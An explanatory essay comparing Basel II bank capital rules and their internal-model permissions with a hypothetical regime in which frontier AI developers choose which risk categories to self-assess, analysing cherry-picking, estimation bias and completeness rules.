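# Selective Self-Assessment: Whether AI Developers Could Choose Which of Their Risks to Assess Themselves

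## Default rules, self-assessment and permission by category

Regulators usually decide how much a firm must do about a risk. A bank must hold a certain amount of its own money against a loan, and a government could require an AI developer to commission outside tests before releasing a model. Such a requirement is a default obligation. Some regulators let a firm use its own assessment of the risk to set the obligation instead, and the regulator's consent to this is a self-assessment permission. If a regulator grants permission separately for each category of risk, a firm has a reason to request it only in the categories where its own assessment reduces its obligation. Doing so is usually called cherry-picking or, more neutrally, selective adoption.

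Banks have been able to choose which of their risks to assess themselves since Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital from the mid-2000s. AI developers do not have this choice, so their case is for now an analogy to banking, which has to be explained first.

### What a bank must hold against a loan

A bank's capital is roughly its assets minus its liabilities. This is the owners' stake, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. *New Governance, Financial Regulation, and Challenges to Legitimacy* (Weber, 2010) gives two reasons why regulators require a minimum: taxpayers may have to pay to rescue a failed bank, and its failure can spread through the wider economy. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international standards, which national authorities turn into binding rules. In the United States, three federal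 bank regulators write the capital rules and often model them on the Basel agreements (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

Some loans are much riskier than others, so the rules weight them:

required capital = exposure × risk weight × 8%

The exposure is the amount the bank stands to lose. Exposure times risk weight gives the bank's risk-weighted assets. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* sets the minimum ratio of total capital to those assets at 8%, before several additional buffers.

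Under the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, the default for credit risk, the regulator sets the risk weight for each loan. In countries that use external credit ratings, a €1 million loan to an unrated company with annual sales above €50 million has a weight of 100%, so the bank needs €80,000 of capital. The weight stays at 100% even if the bank knows the company well and thinks it very safe.

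The alternative is the internal ratings-based approach, or IRB. The bank estimates the borrower's probability of default, the share of the loan it would lose in a default, its exposure at that time and the loan's effective maturity. (Under a "foundation" version of IRB, the bank estimates only the first of these and the supervisor provides the rest.) The regulator's formula then converts the estimates into a risk weight. If the bank estimates a 0.25% chance of default within a year, a 45% loss in a default and a maturity of 2.5 years, the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), a table from Basel II, gives a weight of 49.47%. Required capital falls to €39,576, less than half the amount under the default rules.

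The bank controls only the inputs to the formula, which the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* sets out in its chapter on risk-weight functions. The formula considers a year so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse. In such a year the 0.25% default probability rises to about 6.4%, under the formula's assumption about how strongly company failures are correlated. If the bank loses 45% of the money in those defaults, it loses about 2.9% of the exposure. The formula subtracts the 0.1% or so that the bank expects to lose in an average year, which the rules treat separately, and multiplies the remainder by about 1.43 to allow for the loan's maturity. The result is 3.96% of €1 million.

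Different inputs can push the requirement above the default as well as below it:

| Method | Bank's estimate of default probability | Risk weight | Required capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised | none needed | 100% | €80,000 |
| IRB | 0.25% | 49.47% | €39,576 |
| IRB | 0.50% | 69.61% | €55,688 |
| IRB | 2.00% | 114.86% | €91,888 |

For this kind of loan, the two methods give the same result at a default probability between 1% and 1.3%. A bank gains from using its own estimates if its borrowers are less likely to default than that, and loses if they are more likely to.

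### Permission, partial use and roll-out

A bank needs its supervisor's explicit approval to use IRB. Under the minimum requirements of the Basel Committee (2022), it must show that it meets the standards at the outset and keep showing it afterwards. A country can comply with Basel without offering IRB at all. Where IRB is available, banks adopt it by asset class. The overview chapter of the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* lists nine classes, including lending to governments, to banks and to companies, residential mortgages, and credit-card-style borrowing. Once a bank has adopted IRB for a class, it is expected to keep using it. It may return to the standardised approach only with approval and in extraordinary circumstances, such as selling much of its business in that class.

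Weber traces supervisors' willingness to let banks assess their own risks to the 1990s, when banks' business grew so complex that regulators could no longer see the risks well from outside. The banks had models of those risks, and regulators built the models into the rules to make up for what they didn't know. Weber thinks the harm outweighed the benefit, because regulators became open to capture by the firms whose models they relied on.

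Partial use means that a bank has IRB permission for some exposures and keeps the rest on the standardised approach. If the arrangement has no end date, it is permanent partial use. The current Basel text leaves considerable room for it, because a bank that starts using IRB in an asset class must extend it across that class but not to other classes. Within the class, the bank may leave out only exposures that are immaterial in size and perceived risk, and the supervisor has to agree. In a worked example from the Basel Committee, a partial-use bank has risk-weighted assets in class A of 45 under its own models and 80 under the standardised approach. In class B they are 5 and 32. The bank does not model class C, which counts as 12 either way.

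A supervisor may let a bank adopt IRB in stages, because few banks can build models for a whole asset class in every business unit at once, and some lack the data. The bank must then produce a roll-out plan that specifies how far it will extend IRB and when, and the supervisor must agree to it. In each unit where the bank starts, it has to cover the entire asset class. The Basel Committee wants the plan to be based on practicality rather than "a desire to adopt an approach that minimises its capital charge". This is hard to supervise because it concerns the bank's motive. A bank with excellent mortgage data and very low mortgage losses, for example, can cite the data as its reason for starting with mortgages even if it mainly wants a lower capital charge.

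### The AI counterpart

A frontier AI model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable in existence, can take the place of the loan. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what regulators could require of its developer: risk assessments, safety and security measures, keeping risk below set thresholds, outside scrutiny, disclosure, and sound internal governance. A regulator could enforce some of these requirements before release, for instance by demanding a licence or a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough). This section uses three default obligations drawn from that list: outside testing, required safeguards and delayed release.

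The risks fall into four categories. Cyber misuse is using a model to break into or damage computer systems. Biological misuse is using one to make or spread dangerous pathogens. Harmful manipulation is using one to change what people believe or do, against their interests. Loss of control means that a model acts in ways its developer can no longer direct or stop.

Suppose the regulator permits a developer to assess its own risks for cyber misuse alone. The developer assesses its new model and concludes that the model adds little to what attackers can already do. Based on that assessment, the regulator drops the outside cyber test and the delay that comes with it. The other three categories stay under the default, so the developer's coverage, the share of its categories under self-assessment, is one in four.

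No AI regime is known to work this way. According to the workshop paper *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the voluntary commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit all call on developers to assess systemic risks, but largely leave the method undefined. Self-assessment is part of the default rule in all three, rather than an exemption that a developer earns from a stricter rule. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the US advocacy group ARI, describes something closer to a default obligation. It reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Developers can hardly apply to replace that standard while it is unpublished.

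### Three problems that are easy to confuse

Selective adoption means choosing where to use self-assessment. A bank might seek permission to use IRB for its mortgages, where its own estimates lower the risk weights, and leave its weaker corporate borrowers at the standardised 100% weight. It could do this even if every estimate it files is accurate. Similarly, an AI developer could seek permission to assess its own risk of harmful manipulation, where it expects a mild result, and stay with the default for biological misuse, where an honest assessment might lead to stricter requirements than the regulator's.

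Estimation bias occurs when a firm understates the risk in a category it already assesses itself. If the borrower in the example really has a 0.5% chance of default and the bank reports 0.25%, the bank holds €39,576 instead of the €55,688 that the same formula would require. A developer could get a similar result by testing its model half-heartedly for hacking skills and reporting that it found few.

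A firm can also move activity into whichever category gets the lighter treatment, by changing the activity or its label rather than the firm's permissions or estimates. The Basel Committee anticipated this. While a bank is rolling out IRB, supervisors must refuse capital relief for deals within the banking group that are designed to cut its total capital requirement by transferring credit risk between entities on different approaches. For AI, relabelling could be easy because the boundaries between categories are unclear. A model's ability to write phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords, could count as cyber misuse or as harmful manipulation.

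An auditor who checked every estimate in a bank's files could catch estimation bias but would miss selective adoption, because it leaves no errors in the files.

### Who has borrowed from Basel for AI

Several writers have looked to financial regulation for ideas about governing AI. *Scaling and Sustaining Standards*, a case study on the LessWrong forum, examines the Basel Accords for lessons about possible AI and biosecurity standards. *Frontier AI Lab Misalignment Risk*, also posted there, proposes that AI labs hold capital in proportion to the risk that their models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* draws instead on the supervised self-regulation of stock exchanges and of FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers. That proposal is mainly about who should regulate,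 whereas Basel's internal models raise the question of whose risk estimate should count.

The most detailed of these borrowings is a conference paper from July 2026. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, is concerned with risks that build up across the whole sector, and covers the AI systems that labs run internally. Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot that could later become law. Labs and outside testers would report on cyber, biological and chemical, and persuasion capabilities and on signs of loss of control, which is close to the four categories above. Three scores would then set how strict the controls on a system should be:

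- Effective Compute-at-Risk multiplies the computing power used in training by a factor for the model's autonomy and a factor for its reach, each between 0 and 1.
- Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model. Independent testers and deeper access earn more weight; in Mehta's illustrative figures, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts five times as much as an hour through the ordinary interface.
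- The Alignment Robustness Score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under adversarial pressure and in unfamiliar conditions.

A system with high compute-at-risk or low robustness would face tighter isolation, fewer tools, slower deployment and more audits.

Mehta regards the gaming of these scores as the most structurally important way the scheme could fail. A lab that lowers its autonomy factor from 0.8 to 0.4 halves its compute-at-risk without changing the model. Mehta compares this to banks choosing favourable assumptions for their internal models, and the proposed remedies follow those used in banking. Basel now has an output floor, which prevents a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of the standardised figure. For AI, Mehta suggests standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, disclosure of the lab's own score next to the standardised one, and outside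 audits with penalties for misreporting.

Mehta applies six Basel mechanisms to AI: capital buffers, stricter tiers for the most important institutions, requirements that tighten in a boom, public disclosure, shutdown plans and technically capable supervisors. The six do not include permission to use internal models category by category. So even among the proposals, there is no worked-out AI equivalent of the choice that banks have under IRB.

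Mehta accepts that the comparison with banks has limits. Accountants cannot audit capability as they would a balance sheet, and no market continuously reprices a lab's risk. AI changes in weeks or quarters, while credit cycles take years. There is also no lender of last resort if the safeguards fail. Mehta also acknowledges the objection that ratios and buffers might make AI oversight look rigorous without the conditions that make such tools work. In response, Mehta proposes treating the scores as provisional and testing them in pilot exercises. That seems reasonable for a pilot, but it would be weak grounds for letting a lab's own score reduce its obligations, because a developer has no track record for a catastrophe that has not happened. A bank can check its 0.25% against years of defaults and repayments.

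## How choosing category by category lowers total obligations

A developer can lower its total obligation without understating any risk. As an invented example, suppose precautions are measured in units, each a fixed amount of spending on tests and safeguards, and the default is 8 units in each of the four categories. A new model needs 2 units for harmful manipulation, 6 for cyber misuse, 10 for loss of control and 14 for biological misuse. The needs and the defaults both total 32, so the regulator's default is right on average.

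If the developer accurately assesses all four categories itself, it owes 2 + 6 + 10 + 14 = 32. If it assesses only manipulation and cyber misuse and accepts the default of 8 for each of the other two, it owes 2 + 6 + 8 + 8 = 24. That is a quarter less than the model needs, although every figure the developer filed is correct.

The same thing happens with other numbers. Let Dᵢ be the default obligation in category i and Sᵢ the obligation that self-assessment would give. Then:

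Σ min(Dᵢ, Sᵢ) ≤ min(Σ Dᵢ, Σ Sᵢ)

A firm that picks the lower figure in each category never owes more than it would if it had to use one method throughout. The lower of two figures cannot exceed either of them, so the sum of the lower figures cannot exceed the total under either method. If the default gives the lower figure in one category and self-assessment gives the lower figure in another, the firm owes strictly less by choosing category by category.

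Narrow categories make it easier for a developer to lower its total obligations by choosing a method for each one. If the regulator merged manipulation with biological misuse, and cyber misuse with loss of control, each pair would need 16 units under either method, so the developer would gain nothing by choosing.

Assessment also costs money, so a developer gains from applying only if Dᵢ − Sᵢ exceeds that cost. If each assessment costs the equivalent of 3 units, the developer will apply for manipulation, where it saves 6, but not for cyber misuse, where it saves 2. Its obligations then total 26 units.

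Schlam and Woyand (2023), in *The rollout of internal credit risk models*, apply this reasoning to banks. If all portfolios cost about the same to model, a bank should start with the ones that reduce its risk-weighted assets most and leave the unpromising ones on the standardised approach. They cite an estimate that full adoption of IRB costs a large bank up to 0.05% of its assets, which is €500 on a €1 million loan. If the borrower has a 0.25% chance of default, IRB cuts the capital required by €40,424. Assuming a euro of capital costs the bank five cents a year more than a euro of deposits, the bank saves about €2,000 a year. With a 2% chance of default, it would instead pay about €600 a year more, on top of the €500.

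### The level of the default

The developer's shortfall of 8 units comes entirely from the two categories where the default is too low: 2 units for loss of control and 6 for biological misuse. A higher default shrinks it. With the same four needs and no assessment costs, the totals are:

| Default in each category | Total if the firm assesses nothing | Total under free choice | Shortfall against the 32 needed |
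|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 24 | 8 |
| 10 | 40 | 28 | 4 |
| 12 | 48 | 30 | 2 |
| 14 | 56 | 32 | 0 |

When assessments are accurate, selective adoption does harm only where the default understates some risks. If the default is 14, which covers the most dangerous category, the developer can choose freely without owing too little. But a firm that cannot assess its own risks then owes 56 units, 24 more than its risks require. A regulator that wants to spare such firms will be tempted to set the default near the average, which is too low for the worst categories.

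Bank rules contain both lenient and strict defaults. Gallo (2021), in *The IRB Approach and Bank Lending to Firms*, starts from the fact that loans to high-risk companies require more capital under IRB than under the standardised approach, so the default is the lenient option for those borrowers. For British mortgages, the default was usually stricter. Benetton, Eckley and colleagues (2017), in *Specialisation in mortgage risk under Basel II*, report that the standardised weight was 35% for loans of up to 80% of the property's value. In 2015 the average IRB weight was about 30 percentage points lower for loans below half the property's value. Above 80% the gap was less than 15 points, but IRB was still usually lower. If the lenders' own estimates were right, the mortgage default was too high almost everywhere, and letting lenders choose did little to lower capital below what full coverage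 would have required.

### Errors have the same effect

Now suppose that all four categories truly need 8 units each, and the default is 8. The developer's assessments are imprecise but unbiased, coming out at 5, 7, 9 and 11, which average 8. If the developer uses its own figure only where it is lower than the default, its obligations total 5 + 7 + 8 + 8 = 28. That is 4 units short of the 32 needed, even though the developer hasn't deliberately lowered any estimate, because it keeps the errors in its favour and discards the others.

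If the errors were twice as large, the assessments would be 2, 6, 10 and 14, and the total would fall to 24. A regulator would then see the same figures as in the original example, where the four risks actually differed. Because AI developers lack the loss records that banks have, a low figure for manipulation could reflect either a low risk or a test that happened to understate it.

### Obligations that add up, and obligations where the strictest decides

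A bank's capital is a single pool that absorbs losses on any loan, so the bank's protection depends on the total. Surplus capital held against safe mortgages, for example, also protects the bank against bad corporate loans.

Most AI precautions are not interchangeable in this way. A safeguard against manipulation does nothing to stop someone making a pathogen. In the original example, the default required 6 more units against manipulation than the model needed. Dropping them leaves protection against biological misuse unchanged, at 8 units where the model needs 14. The harm is that the developer has no reason to reveal this shortfall. Errors are worse in this respect, because they leave the model with 5 units against manipulation when it needs 8. Full coverage would restore the total to 32 by adding surplus precautions against other risks, which would not fix the shortfall against manipulation.

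Some obligations are not summed across the four risk categories. A developer releases a model once, and if the strictest requirement alone governs the release, the relevant figure is the maximum of the four. Under the default, that maximum is 8. If the developer assesses manipulation and cyber misuse itself, the requirements become 2, 6, 8 and 8, so the maximum is still 8 and the developer has gained nothing from paying for the two assessments. Assessing all four categories itself would raise the maximum to 14.

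Only a developer with mild results in every category could benefit under such a rule. If its true needs were 2, 3, 5 and 6, it could lower the requirement from 8 to 6, but only with permission to assess itself in all four categories. Developers would have little reason to cherry-pick categories but more reason to underestimate the most dangerous one, since that figure alone would set the requirement.

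The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, contains both kinds of obligation. Developers who sign it commit to writing scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes how they must also analyse each risk, using methods such as model evaluations and monitoring after release. The law firm Kennedys adds that they must be able to show the safeguards in place for each one. This work grows with the number of risks. To release a model, however, developers must repeat the process until risk is acceptable across all the identified risks, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. A mild finding on manipulation therefore cannot make up for an unacceptable one on biological misuse.

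The AI company Anthropic used a similar mixture in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, before it issued a substantially different third version (Anthropic, 2026). Under the earlier policy, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons triggered two standards, one for protecting against misuse and one for preventing theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Safeguards against misuse are partly specific to the danger, so each additional danger adds work. Security for the weights protects the whole model, so a second dangerous capability that calls for the same level of security adds little. The original version also had a gate. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment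 if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

Each outside test adds a fee, but if the testers work in parallel, the delay is only as long as the slowest test. A developer that avoids the cyber test but must still wait for a slower biological test saves a fee but releases no earlier. Selective adoption is therefore most useful to a developer whose main burden is the cost of many separate tests and safeguards, and of little use to one that mainly wants to release sooner.

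### Formal models of the choice

So far each category has had a single self-assessed figure. In practice a firm may have several plausible models of the same risk and can choose which one to file. *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2019) analyses that choice for a bank that already uses internal models and has the standardised approach mainly as a fallback. The paper therefore concerns estimation bias, which compounds the problem of category-by-category choice because a firm that can pick the model with the lowest estimate has a lower Sᵢ to compare with the default.

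The set-up is clearest in an earlier working version, Colliard (2015). A bank has a fixed amount of capital and takes insured deposits, so its depositors have no reason to worry about its risks. Its shareholders can lose no more than their stake. The bank knows which model correctly predicts how many borrowers will default, but the regulator doesn't. The model the bank reports determines its required capital ratio, which limits how much it can lend. With €50 million of capital, a bank can lend €1 billion at a ratio of 5% and €1.25 billion at 4%. Reporting a false model has drawbacks for the bank, which must persuade its supervisor and may make bad decisions in the process. Colliard assumes that these drawbacks grow as the reported model gets further from the truth, but not fast enough to keep banks honest by themselves.

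The regulator can solve the problem with penalties if the models make clearly different predictions about ordinary losses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safe bank has a 90% chance of low losses and a risky bank a 60% chance, and that they would earn 9 and 8 on the standardised approach. The regulator lets a bank that reports the safe model keep 10 after low losses and nothing after high ones. A bank that reports the risky model keeps 8 either way. The safe bank then expects 9 from reporting truthfully. The risky bank would expect only 6 from posing as safe, so it prefers to report truthfully and keep 8.

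This fails if the models make the same predictions for ordinary years and differ only about disasters. By the time losses reveal that a report was false, the bank has failed and the regulator has nothing left to take. Colliard finds three solutions, all unattractive. The regulator can rescue failed banks that had honestly reported high risk, demand so much capital that banks survive long enough to be punished, or let banks that admit to being risky keep extra profit. The same problem applies to AI, because two assessments of biological misuse may differ only in the probability they assign to a rare catastrophe, and a developer that caused one might be unable to pay for the damage.

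Without penalties, the best available rule in the 2015 version makes capital requirements respond less to reported risk than they would if the regulator knew the true risk. At the extreme, the requirement does not depend on the report at all, so the bank has no reason to distort it. In the published version, the supervisor can also deter biased models by auditing them, and it makes requirements less sensitive to risk to save on auditing. A national supervisor may even tolerate biased models if the capital ratios it prefers differ from those set internationally.

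Colliard also derives a way to distinguish strategy from honest error. Banks that choose risk models strategically should file more optimistic ones when demand for loans rises or when capital requirements become more sensitive to reported risk, while honest errors should not vary with either. In Colliard's model, a minimum capital ratio that ignores risk can encourage optimistic filings. It restricts lending by the safest banks, which raises interest rates and gives riskier banks above the minimum more to gain from optimism.

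Closer inspection does not always help either. *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) describes a bank that can build several models and show the regulator only some of them. In the paper's example, a bank with $1 of debt considers a project that costs $1. The project's expected profit is −0.8, −0.2, −0.2 or 0.6, depending on which of four equally likely situations the bank is in. The regulator wants the bank to invest only in the last situation. The shareholders can leave part of any loss to the creditors, so they would also invest in one of the two situations with an expected loss of 0.2.

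The bank can build a crude model, which detects only the worst situation, or a precise one, which identifies all four. If the regulator inspects everything, the bank builds only the crude model and invests in the other three situations, for an average gain of 0.05 to shareholders and creditors together. If the regulator looks only at the crude model, the bank also builds the precise one for its own use and avoids one of the bad investments, which raises the gain to 0.10. With a debt of only $0.80, however, the bank builds the precise model even under full inspection, and the gain is 0.15. The best amount of inspection therefore depends on how much the bank itself gains from knowing its risks. An AI developer that had to hand over every test for dangerous capabilities might likewise run fewer of them.

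This literature is small. *Banks Next Top Model*, which studies how a regulator should set capital requirements and penalties together, names only four theoretical studies of internal models for trading losses, including those by Colliard and by Leitner and Yilmaz.

Feess and Hege (2004), in *The Basel II Accord*, model the choice between the standardised approach and IRB itself. They imagine two banks and an equal mix of safe and risky projects. One bank can pay for a rating system that tells the projects apart. If it prefers safe projects, it selects them, the regulator lowers its capital requirements, and it grows. The other bank is left with worse projects and is more likely to fail. Society can still be better off than if both banks used the standardised approach, because the safer bank does more of the lending. But the first bank's shareholders ignore the damage to the second when they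 decide whether to invest in the rating system. Feess and Hege therefore conclude that a rush of banks into IRB would not prove that the arrangement is efficient.

### Specialisation or cherry-picking

A bank can end up using IRB only for safe loans without trying to avoid a stricter requirement, because borrowers choose the bank that offers them the lower rate. Repullo and Suarez, in *Loan Pricing under Basel Capital Requirements* (2003), analyse a competitive market in which safe companies get cheaper loans from IRB banks, while risky companies avoid higher rates by borrowing from banks on the standardised approach.

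Benetton and colleagues found a similar pattern in about 7 million British mortgages made between 2005 and 2015. After Basel II took effect, IRB lenders increased their discount on loans of up to 75% of the property's value by 0.31 percentage points more than other lenders did. The share of such loans in their lending also rose by 11 percentage points more than at other lenders. IRB lenders were specialising in the ordinary way, in response to the relative capital cost of each loan, but this concentrated the riskier mortgages in lenders that tended to have less sophisticated risk management.

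When a bank has IRB permission for its safe mortgages but uses the default approach for its corporate loans, its supervisor cannot easily tell why. The bank may have decades of mortgage data but too few corporate defaults to build a model. It may have moved into safe mortgages because the rules required little capital for them. Or it may know that its corporate loans would need more capital under IRB.

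A bank's honest technical reasons for choosing a category also tend to coincide with its financial ones. The consultancy d-fine's *IRBA for Everyone* advises small banks to seek permission for the classes that suit internal models well and are likely to save a lot of capital, with retail lending as the typical case. *Modelling demand deposits and interest rate risk sharing* (Dal Borgo, 2018) found a comparable overlap in Mexico, where banks may use an internal model to treat customers' deposits as longer-term funding. Banks with stable deposits and more long-term, fixed-rate assets were more likely to adopt the model. Stable deposits justify its assumption, and banks with long-term assets benefit in the capital calculation from the longer deposit maturity.

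The strongest evidence of selective choice would be what the firm knows about the categories it leaves on the default. Feess and Hege assume, realistically, that a bank can improve its internal ratings without asking to be regulated by them. If those ratings imply a risk weight well above 100% for its corporate loans, the bank can no longer convincingly cite a lack of data as its reason for staying on the standardised approach. An AI developer that privately tests for biological misuse but seeks permission to self-assess only manipulation would have similar evidence in its records.

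## The case for requiring self-assessment in every category

If a regulator cannot tell why a firm chose to assess certain categories itself, it can remove the choice. Under a completeness rule, a firm that uses its own assessment to set any of its obligations must do so for all of them. One bank might start with mortgages because it has good data on them, while another might do so to avoid a high charge on its corporate loans. The rule requires both banks to assess every category, so the supervisor does not have to work out their motives.

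### The Basel Committee's reasons

The Basel Committee's *The Internal Ratings-Based Approach* (2001), a consultation paper, proposed such a rule for banks. The paper gives IRB two aims: to make capital requirements respond more closely to risk, and to encourage banks to keep improving their risk management. A chapter near the end deals with banks that have only partly moved to IRB. The Committee wanted minimum capital to "continue to provide prudential coverage" during the move and wanted to prevent cherry-picking. It listed three ways in which a bank could use partial adoption to soften the new requirements:

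- It could adopt IRB only for low-risk business, such as loans to highly rated borrowers.
- It could adopt IRB only in subsidiaries with safer loans, or in those with few very large loans to single borrowers, and book the rest elsewhere in the group. (The 2001 draft would have charged IRB banks more for depending on a few big borrowers.)
- It could use guarantees or credit derivatives, contracts that pass the loss on a loan to someone else, to shift high-risk exposures from an IRB subsidiary to a standardised one.

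The Committee therefore proposed requiring any group that used IRB for some exposures to extend it to all exposures and all significant business units "within a reasonably short period of time". The group would agree an "aggressive" roll-out plan with its home supervisor. Until it had finished the roll-out, deals between its IRB and standardised units would earn no capital relief. The only exemption was for exposures in minor business units that were immaterial in size and risk, and supervisors could demand extra capital for those.

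The Committee did not explain how partial adoption weakens coverage, but the earlier example with four AI risks shows one way. The default of 8 units matched the average need across all four. Once the developer assesses manipulation and cyber misuse itself, the two categories left on the default need 12 units on average but still get 8. If the regulator raises the default to 12, the developer will assess loss of control itself too, and biological misuse will still get too little. Only a default of 14 would be enough, and that would overburden firms that cannot assess their own risks. A completeness rule immediately brings a self-assessing developer to the 32 units its four risks need in total, and leaves the default at 8 for everyone else.

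Basel II kept the principle in 2004 but loosened the terms. Under the Basel Committee's *The First Pillar*, the part of the agreement on minimum capital, a bank that adopts IRB for part of its holdings "is expected to extend it across the entire banking group". The roll-out plan had to be "exacting, yet realistic" instead of aggressive, and the text no longer mentioned a reasonably short period. Supervisors could exempt immaterial asset classes, and had to refuse capital relief only for internal deals designed to reduce the group's total capital requirement.

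The 2004 text was stricter about shareholdings. A bank that adopted IRB for any of its lending to companies, banks, governments or households had to adopt it for its shareholdings at the same time, unless they were immaterial. This is a precedent for tying one category to another without phasing. In 2017 the Committee dropped the wider expectation that a bank using IRB for some categories would extend it to the rest.

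### The American version

The United States required banks to apply IRB to all their material portfolios at once. The OCC (2007), which supervises national banks, issued the final rule jointly with the other federal bank regulators. Any bank with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure had to use the most advanced form of IRB, and smaller banks could opt in. In both cases, the bank could not use its own estimates to reduce its capital requirement until it had included all these portfolios, and its subsidiary banks also had to use IRB unless their supervisor exempted them.

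A bank could leave out only portfolios that were immaterial when added together. Some commenters wanted the regulators to judge each portfolio separately. Under that test, a bank could have left out 20 portfolios that each held 2% of its loans, for a total of 40% of its lending. The regulators refused because they did not want a material part of a bank's exposures to stay permanently outside the new standards for measuring and managing risk. They also refused to let banks mix approaches in the first years, which Basel II allowed, and one reason they gave was to prevent "cherry picking."

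A US bank could still build its models one at a time, but it got no capital relief until they were all ready. If relief came portfolio by portfolio, a bank could start with the profitable ones and then stall. According to the FDIC's *Interagency Statement*, which explains how banks qualified, a bank's plan had to cover every portfolio, justify every exclusion and set measurable milestones. The bank then calculated its capital under both the old rules and its own models for at least four quarters, while the old rules still applied. After that, its requirement could fall to no less than 95%, then 90%, then 85% of the old figure, with at least a year at each step. A bank that bought another had 24 months to bring the new loans into its models.

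In the lecture slides *The Rocky Road to Implementation of Basel II in the US*, Herring (2007) names 11 banks that the rule was likely to bind and notes that making it mandatory eased worries about cherry-picking. The European Union instead let all its banks choose among approaches, with up to 168 ways to implement them.

The US rules on internal models have since changed and may soon change again. The largest banks now calculate their capital requirement under both the standardised approach and their own models, and must meet the stricter result, so their models can never bring it below the standardised figure, as Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration* explains. In March 2026 the regulators proposed to abolish the model-based calculation for these banks, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* adds that models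 would remain for market risk, meaning losses from changes in market prices, but not for credit risk. The Federal Reserve backed the proposals by six votes to one, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reports. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) gives 10 December 2026 as the date of its vote on the final rules. If they pass as proposed, the United States will stop relying on internal models for loan portfolios, having once insisted on them for every one.

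### A completeness rule for AI developers

Under this rule, an AI developer that used its own assessment to set its obligations for cyber misuse would also have to do so for biological misuse, harmful manipulation and loss of control, even where the resulting obligations exceeded the default. Running the tests and filing the results would not be enough. In the example, the developer would owe 14 units against biological misuse instead of 8.

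In one respect, the case is stronger for AI than for banks. AI precautions are not interchangeable, so the regulator needs the developer to accept the stricter obligation for biological misuse specifically, and it can offer relief on manipulation in exchange. If the regulator grants that relief without getting the stricter obligation in return, it has nothing left to offer.

Requiring self-assessment in every category also affects what firms do once they have permission. Cole, Roberts and colleagues (2007), in *Implementation of Advanced Capital Adequacy Framework (Basel II Draft Final Rule)*, a Federal Reserve staff memo, point out that requiring the same capital for every unsecured corporate loan gives a bank a reason to shed its safe loans and keep the risky ones. Any category that stays on a flat default keeps this incentive. A developer on the default must hold 8 units for biological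 misuse whether its model's risk warrants 8 or 14, so it cannot reduce its obligation by making the model safer, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data. Cole and colleagues also credit preparations for the rule with substantial improvements in how banks measured risk, though they were recommending the rule at the time.

The rule would have to cover all of a developer's significant models as well as the four categories. Otherwise, a developer might ask to assess a small customer-service model itself and leave its most capable model on the default, just as a bank might adopt IRB only in its safest subsidiary.

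There is a similar choice within a single assessment. In 2001 the Basel Committee considered whether a bank could use its own estimate of the loss in a default while keeping the supervisor's figure for the exposure. The Committee saw that this invited cherry-picking, but worried that demanding every estimate at once would discourage banks. As a compromise, it let a bank start with any of the estimates and expected it to add the others soon afterwards. A developer's cyber assessment might likewise combine estimates of the model's hacking ability, the strength of its safeguards and the number of people who could misuse it. A developer that supplied only the most flattering estimate would be cherry-picking within one category.

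### Weak assessments

Full coverage makes the regulator rely on a firm's worst assessments as well as its best. With the imprecise assessments in the earlier example, full coverage gets the total right but leaves one category 3 units short of the 8 it needs, while the default would have been right in every category.

Errors in banking were much larger than that, and covering every portfolio gives no protection if all the estimates are too optimistic. Herring describes a comparison in which seven banks assigned risk weights to the same portfolio of mortgages. The weights ranged from less than 1% to 74%, mainly because the banks used different methods. On a €1 million mortgage, the required capital would range from less than €800 to €59,200. In a trial of the new rules at 26 US banks, required capital fell by more than 26% at over half of them, partly because the data came from a good point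 in the business cycle.

Defenders can reply that a regulator can require an assessment in every category and still reject a bad one. Under the US rule, a bank had to meet the standards throughout its business before its estimates could lower its capital requirement. By the same logic, a developer with a good cyber assessment and a poor one for loss of control would stay on the default for both. The drawback is that the regulator would make no use of the good assessment. Regulators may also be tempted to relax the standards for the hardest category so that somebody can qualify. The Committee held in 2001 that standards should not depend on how many banks ought to pass, yet Basel II initially let supervisors accept two years of data instead of five.

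Basel II also had a halfway method for specialised lending such as project finance. A bank that could not estimate default probabilities for these loans sorted them into grades, and the regulator set the risk weight for each grade: 70% for strong loans, 90% for good, 115% for satisfactory and 250% for weak. A developer could similarly place its model at one of a few levels of loss-of-control risk, each with fixed safeguards. This requires only a rough judgement, but the developer could easily skew it in its own favour, just as a bank had an incentive to grade a doubtful loan satisfactory rather than weak to get the lower weight.

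### The cost of entry

Four assessments at 3 units each cost 12 units. The developer in the original example would therefore bear 44 units in obligations and costs if it applied, against 32 if it stayed on the default, so it would not apply. A developer with milder risks of 2, 3, 5 and 6 would bear 28 and would still benefit from applying. If an assessment costs a small firm as much as a large one, small firms will apply less often, and their larger rivals will have the lower obligations. Herring reports that smaller US banks feared this outcome from Basel II, worrying that big banks with lower capital requirements would undercut their prices or buy them.

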